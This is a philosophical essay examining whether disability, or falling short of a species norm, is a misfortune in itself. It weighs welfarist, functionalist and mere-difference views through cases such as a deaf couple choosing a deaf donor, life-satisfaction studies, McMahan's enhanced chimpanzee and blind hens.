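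In a later paper she gave two further reasons. Becoming disabled can harm a person even if being disabled does not, and people generally shouldn't interfere with others in such important ways without their consent. Kahane and Savulescu replied that these reasons don't cover every case. A bystander who watches a stranger walk into danger hasn't interfered with anyone, and a fetus has no way of life to give up. *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong* likewise argues that the two reasons fail in several cases.

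Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, answers that becoming disabled can be a serious harm, so the bystander should step in if he easily can. She sees no need for a single explanation of why causing disability is wrong, because people can cause it in so many ways. She also thinks the objection gets its force from the assumption that disability is bad, which many disabled people deny.

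The appeal to non-interference also seems to forbid too much. Fritz (2022), in *Removing Disability in Children*, argues that it would forbid parents to remove a child's disability, and that we should protect children's interests instead. Barnes says the mere-difference view doesn't itself require a particular position on this.

Many readers will still think it wrong to deafen a fetus, even in a society that treats deaf people well. But this gives little support to the view that falling short of the species norm is a misfortune in itself, because it would also seem wrong to give a child a drug that lowered their IQ from 160 to 140, which is still far above the norm. In both cases we may be objecting to the loss of a valuable ability.

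### Two definitions of disability

Savulescu and Kahane's welfarist account defines a disability as a lasting physical or psychological trait that significantly lowers a person's well-being in their circumstances, leaving aside the effects of prejudice. It doesn't matter whether the trait is normal. A tendency to store fat helps people survive a famine, but it is a disability where food is plentiful and people get little exercise. Poor impulse control may be a greater disability than a missing arm. On this account everyone has disabilities, and it makes no difference whether a person is short because of a genetic abnormality or ordinary variation.

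One of their reasons for leaving normality out is that it depends on what other people are like. But friendship depends on other people too, and many of us value it for its own sake.

The definition doesn't settle the question either, because it leaves open what well-being is. A perfectionist who believes that normal functioning is part of living well could accept the definition and conclude that Nora is disabled to some degree. *Well-being and enhancement* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the welfarist account of enhancement, arguing that any reasons it gives us come from the theory of well-being behind it.

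Koon (2022), in *The Medical Model, With a Human Face*, defends a definition of disability closer to ordinary usage. On his account, a disability is a lasting biological dysfunction that causes significant impairment, meaning difficulty with ordinary activities such as washing, working and keeping up friendships. He defines functions by their evolutionary history, unlike Boorse, and sets aside the effects of prejudice, as Savulescu and Kahane do.

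Koon objects that the welfarist account counts the wrong people as disabled. It implies that a deaf woman whose life is no worse for her deafness isn't disabled, while a lazy or irritable man may be. If we used the definition to allocate public money, we might take money from sign-language interpreters and spend it on moving walkways for the lazy. Savulescu and Kahane accept that their definition departs from common usage, but they want to focus on what makes lives go worse. They could also say that a deaf woman may need an interpreter to live as well as she does.

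Koon objects to Barnes's view for a different reason. Barnes counts a physical condition as a disability if the disability rights movement's own principles would include it among the conditions for which the movement seeks justice. Koon says she can call disability a mere difference only because she leaves out psychological conditions, such as major depression and schizophrenia. He also asks why society should spend so much to help people who are merely different. Suppose a cheap artificial leg would let a man hold a job and take part in public life, but only with moderate difficulty, while a slightly more expensive one would fully restore his mobility. Koon thinks the state should buy the better leg, and that only a duty to people with dysfunctions explains why. A simpler explanation is that the better leg would make walking easier for the man.

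Koon argues that normality matters morally because we have a "primitive" duty to help people whose bodies malfunction, one we can't reduce to a duty to promote well-being. He doesn't claim that disability always makes people's lives worse. In his main example, we can help only one of two men, and either would benefit equally. One is impaired by a disability, and the other has a harder life because he is impulsive or short-tempered. Koon thinks almost everyone would choose to help the disabled man.

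Many people probably would, but we may also be reluctant to reward a bad temper. Koon replies that desert can't explain the difference, since we help people who were paralysed through their own reckless driving. A better test would compare two conditions that nobody blames people for. Suppose two children have the same difficulty learning to read, one because of a slight brain injury and the other because of dyslexia. Koon admits that dyslexia may not be a dysfunction, because reading is so recent that natural selection has probably not shaped our brains for it. Yet it is hard to believe that the injured child has a stronger claim to a teacher's help. Koon suggests that we might go on counting dyslexia as a disability because doctors already do, but that would protect the dyslexic child's claim without explaining why the child has one.

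### The deaf couple

In 2002 the press reported that Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, a deaf couple in the United States, had sought a deaf sperm donor. They chose a friend with five generations of deafness in his family, and their son Gauvin was born in 2001. They said that deafness was an identity, not a medical affliction, and that a hearing child would be a blessing and a deaf child a special blessing.

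Savulescu and Kahane think deafness usually makes a good life harder to achieve, because it cuts people off from music and voices and makes it harder to get by where most people communicate by speech. They don't think all of these disadvantages come from injustice, since a deaf person also can't hear an approaching tiger. They conclude that there is usually a reason to prefer a hearing child. But they allow that deafness might be a trivial disability for someone who lived entirely within a well-resourced deaf community. They add that for some deaf adults, whose plans are closely tied to being deaf, *hearing* would be a kind of disability.

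Kahane and Savulescu also point out that a hearing person can learn to sign but a deaf person can't listen to classical music. Barnes calls this comparison simplistic because it ignores what writers on deafness call "Deaf Gain", the experiences and forms of communication distinctive of deaf people. She thinks choosing to conceive a disabled child is sometimes acceptable. In her earlier paper, she argued that rejecting an embryo because it would be disabled is blameworthy, much like rejecting one because it would be gay.

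Koon counts deafness as a disability even for a student who seldom leaves Gallaudet University, where daily life suits deaf people, because he measures impairment by how people fare in mainstream society. Yet he thinks that deaf parents who deliberately conceive deaf children do not deserve condemnation.

If the couple had chosen another donor, they would have had a different child, so they didn't make Gauvin worse off than he would otherwise have been. Anyone who thinks that falling short of the norm is bad in itself must therefore object to their choice on other grounds, such as that it would have been better for a hearing child to exist instead. Savulescu and Kahane can say something similar, but only if a hearing child could have expected a better life. Someone who thinks falling short is bad in itself must see some reason for regret even if both children's lives would have been equally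 good in every other way.

### What people say about their lives

In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published a study based on interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the "disability paradox", because most outsiders imagine such lives are undesirable. The interviews are good evidence against assuming that serious disability makes people miserable. But nearly half of those with serious disabilities gave less favourable answers, and such interviews can't show how the same people felt before they became disabled.

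Panel studies question the same people year after year, so they can compare people's satisfaction with life before and after they become disabled. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas published an analysis of two large panel surveys, one German and one British. The German survey followed 679 people who acquired a long-term disability, for about seven years before it and seven years after. The British survey followed 272 such people for about three and a half years before and five years after. Their satisfaction with life fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, and recovered little. On a bell curve, a fall of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle to below about 84% of people.

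The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found more recovery in a British panel study published in 2008. They estimated that people regained roughly 30% to 50% of the satisfaction they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was. Both teams found that average satisfaction stayed lower than before the disability.

These averages concern people who became disabled, many of whom probably also faced pain, illness or the loss of a job. They provide little evidence about people who have been deaf all their lives. Barnes adds that even if disabled people were worse off on average, the cause might be stigma. If gay people in a hostile country were less satisfied than others, we would blame the country's hostility.

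Philosophers also disagree about how to interpret people's satisfaction once they have adapted. A man who rates his life at seven out of ten after a spinal injury may be as happy as when he gave that answer before it, or he may mean that his life is good given the injury. One way to reduce this problem is to ask people how they feel at a particular moment. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues used handheld computers to ask 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people about their moods repeatedly for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy group, who had imagined that dialysis would make them much less happy.

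Another worry is that, as the economist Amartya Sen observed, deprived people often cut back their desires and take pleasure in small mercies. Philosophers call these lowered desires "adaptive preferences". For example, Glackin, in *Three Aristotelian Accounts of Disease and Disability*, reports that people in Kerala, which has India's highest life expectancy, complain of ill health far more often than people in Bihar, which has the lowest. If disabled people are content because they have lowered their desires in this way, their contentment doesn't prove that they have lost nothing.

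Barnes replies that we can't call a preference adaptive unless we already think the person has adjusted to something bad, and whether disability is bad is the point in dispute. We distrust an abused wife's contentment because we know someone is wronging her, whereas a person can be disabled without anyone having wronged them. But people can also get used to hunger after a drought, and the hunger is bad for them even if nobody caused it. Barnes is more convincing when she says disabled people's testimony is fallible but still better evidence than what other people imagine.

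Such evidence can't settle whether normality has intrinsic value. If a perfect survey found that people who can't smell were exactly as satisfied as everyone else, a believer in the norm could accept the result and still hold that Nora is missing something, even though she is content. If the survey found that they were less satisfied, a sceptic could accept that too, and say that their condition was bad because it made them unhappy. Savulescu and Kahane point out that equal satisfaction shows equal well-being only if well-being consists in how people feel. Someone who uses satisfaction data to argue that normality is worthless in itself therefore relies on a theory of well-being that the data can't establish.

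### The chimpanzee that loses its added abilities

Comparisons between species can test whether the species norm matters in a way that surveys can't. A healthy dog can't write poetry or plan its life, but we don't think it is unfortunate. A human adult with the mind of a dog does seem unfortunate, even if she is equally content. The obvious explanation is that the dog is normal for its kind and she isn't. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan calls this the Species Norm Account. On this view, a being is unfortunate if its well-being is far below the levels possible with the mental capacities characteristic of its species.

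To test the Species Norm Account, McMahan imagines scientists genetically engineering a chimpanzee to have the mind of a ten-year-old child. It uses its new abilities for some years before brain damage returns it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee. It then lives contentedly among others of its kind. Because it is now as normal as they are, the account implies that it is no more unfortunate. McMahan thinks it is clearly more unfortunate than they are, just as a human being would be after a comparable loss.

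One might answer that the chimpanzee has lost something but isn't badly off now, as a very rich man can lose a million dollars and still be rich. McMahan says this reply works only if the enhanced animal was better off than before, and wasn't a monster whose good lay in being an ordinary chimpanzee. If we accept that the animal lost something good, we have to compare its present life with what it could once do, because the norm for its species was never higher than its present state.

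McMahan then supposes that the enhanced chimpanzees have young like themselves, who eventually outnumber the ordinary ones. If the species norm rises, the ordinary chimpanzees become unfortunate even though nothing in their lives has changed. Foot and Thompson could reply that a life form doesn't change just because most of the animals do. One might also object that the enhanced chimpanzees are a new species, but McMahan answers that human beings with severe inherited cognitive impairments would then also count as a separate species, and the human norm could no longer explain why they seem unfortunate.

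McMahan also compares three men whose minds and level of contentment are like a dog's. Two are in this state after a stroke, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and a very dull man, and the third has had a severe cognitive impairment all his life. They belong to the same species and have the same well-being, so on the Species Norm Account they are equally unfortunate. But Russell's case seems the worst, and the obvious reason is how much he had before the stroke.

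McMahan concludes, with some hesitation, that we should judge how well a being is doing by the highest capacities it has had or originally had the potential to develop. Suppose two infants will never develop beyond infancy, one because of a brain injury and the other because of an impairment it has had from the start. McMahan's proposal has the disturbing consequence that only the injured infant is unfortunate. He suggests that it would be more important to repair the injured infant's brain than to enlarge the other's, but admits that his proposal faces serious objections.

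Many people will feel that both infants are unfortunate, and the species norm explains this more easily. Grau argues in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* that McMahan's later framework has more room for species in judgments about deprivation than McMahan allows. The infants are probably the best case for the norm, but the chimpanzee case shows that it can't be the only standard.

### A duplicate and some blind hens

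We can isolate the norm further by comparing two beings who are internally identical. Suppose people much like us evolved on another planet, but their noses only warm the air and have never been able to smell. One of them, Mira, matches Nora cell for cell. She moves into Nora's street, buys the same gas alarm and enjoys the same food. Thompson thinks the same materials can amount to different things in different forms of life. On his account, Nora has a defect and Mira does not. If a defect is a misfortune in itself, Nora is worse off than Mira.

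That is hard to believe, because the only relevant difference between them is what their ancestors and relatives are like. A defender could answer that facts outside us can affect how well our lives go. A woman whose husband secretly despises her may be worse off than a duplicate whose husband loves her, even if neither ever notices a difference. But she cares whether her husband loves her, whereas Nora may not care what her great-grandmother could smell. If Nora did want to share the smells her family talked about, her frustrated wish would explain the loss, and Mira could have a similar wish about her neighbours. The case supports the same conclusion as Dorsey's Neanderthals, without relying on a difference in abilities.

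The case of blind hens seems to support the view that falling short of the species norm is a misfortune in itself. A mutation makes some chickens blind from hatching, and they appear to suffer less than sighted birds when farmers keep them in crowded conditions. In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson discussed this as the "blind chicken problem". If welfare is all that matters, farmers who are going to crowd their hens anyway seem to have a good reason to breed blind ones. Most people find the idea repugnant, and one explanation is that hens are meant to see.

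But we may also be objecting to the farmers, who could give the hens more space instead of changing the birds to suit the shed. Blindness also deprives hens of things they might enjoy in better surroundings. We can set these objections aside by imagining blind hens in a large, safe yard, with hearing and smell so acute that they find food, keep company and avoid foxes as well as any sighted bird. Much of the repugnance would probably disappear. Someone who still thought these hens were unfortunate would really disagree with the welfarist, but some of the remaining unease might just be a dislike of tampering with animals.

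### Nussbaum's species norm

Martha Nussbaum gives the species norm a political role in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argues that a just society should ensure that everyone reaches a minimum level of central capabilities. Her list includes bodily health, the use of the senses, practical reason, friendship and play. As in her essay on Aristotle, she chooses the items for their ethical importance.

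Nussbaum wants the same list of capabilities to apply to disabled people. If governments used a shorter list or a lower threshold for them, she says, officials could easily excuse themselves from providing expensive or difficult help. This is a strong practical argument for a common standard for what governments owe people. Someone who judged a deaf child only by what deaf children had achieved in the past might never ask what she could do with better teaching. But the argument doesn't show that everyone who lacks a capability on the list is missing something of value.

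She also observes that a child with a severe cognitive disability has to live among human beings and can't flourish among chimpanzees instead. That is true, and it is a good reason to help the child take part in human life. But her species then matters because of the company she will keep and the help she will need. A chimpanzee raised among people and unable ever to leave them would also have to find its happiness among them.

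Glackin objects that the norm defeats Nussbaum's own purpose. She rightly refuses to treat disabled people as a separate and lower type, but he thinks regarding them as inferior examples of the same type is no better. He compares this with Aristotle's view that women are a natural deformity. Nussbaum answers that Aristotle applied his method badly, and that a fair observer would have found women's abilities comparable to men's. Glackin replies that this makes respect for women depend on what abilities they turn out to have, and some disabled people do lack abilities on Nussbaum's list.

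Glackin prefers to judge people by standards that suit them. He mentions the sprinter Jason Smyth, who has about a tenth of normal vision and missed qualifying for the 2012 Olympics by 0.04 seconds. He thinks we should help disabled athletes compete against anyone where possible, and otherwise judge them by Paralympic standards, not as inferior Olympians.

The comparison with Aristotle is not quite fair. Aristotle was wrong about what women could do, but a blind person can't see, and saying so need not be an insult. Nussbaum also holds that all human beings have equal dignity whatever their abilities. Glackin's point is stronger when a person has good reason to want a different kind of body. His example is Tanner Sack, a character in China Miéville's novel *The Scar*. A court punishes Tanner by having tentacles attached to his chest. He later finds work underwater in a floating city, where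 people treat him as an equal, and he also pays for gills and webbed fingers. Each change takes him further from the human norm, but the later ones help him do work he values. It is hard to say what he loses by choosing them, apart from being typical.

Glackin concludes that the best standard for judging a life is usually that of the person living it. He accepts that some people will have adaptive preferences and settle for less than they could have, but says that once they are fully informed, we must respect their choices even if we regret them. This is a reasonable rule about who should decide, but a competent person can still make a decision that is bad for her.

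Some philosophers also claim that belonging to the human species affects a being's moral standing, meaning how much its interests count and what rights it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* entry describes this as one way to explain why people with severe cognitive disabilities have the same standing as everyone else. Kieran Setiya has defended the moral importance of being human against the charge that it is a prejudice like racism. Shelly Kagan has suggested that many people really care that a human with such a disability *could have been* a person, meaning someone rational and self-aware. Neither claim implies that falling short of the norm is a misfortune. Nora could have full moral standing because she is human and still lose nothing by being unable to smell. A puppy that can't walk can be unlucky whatever its moral standing.
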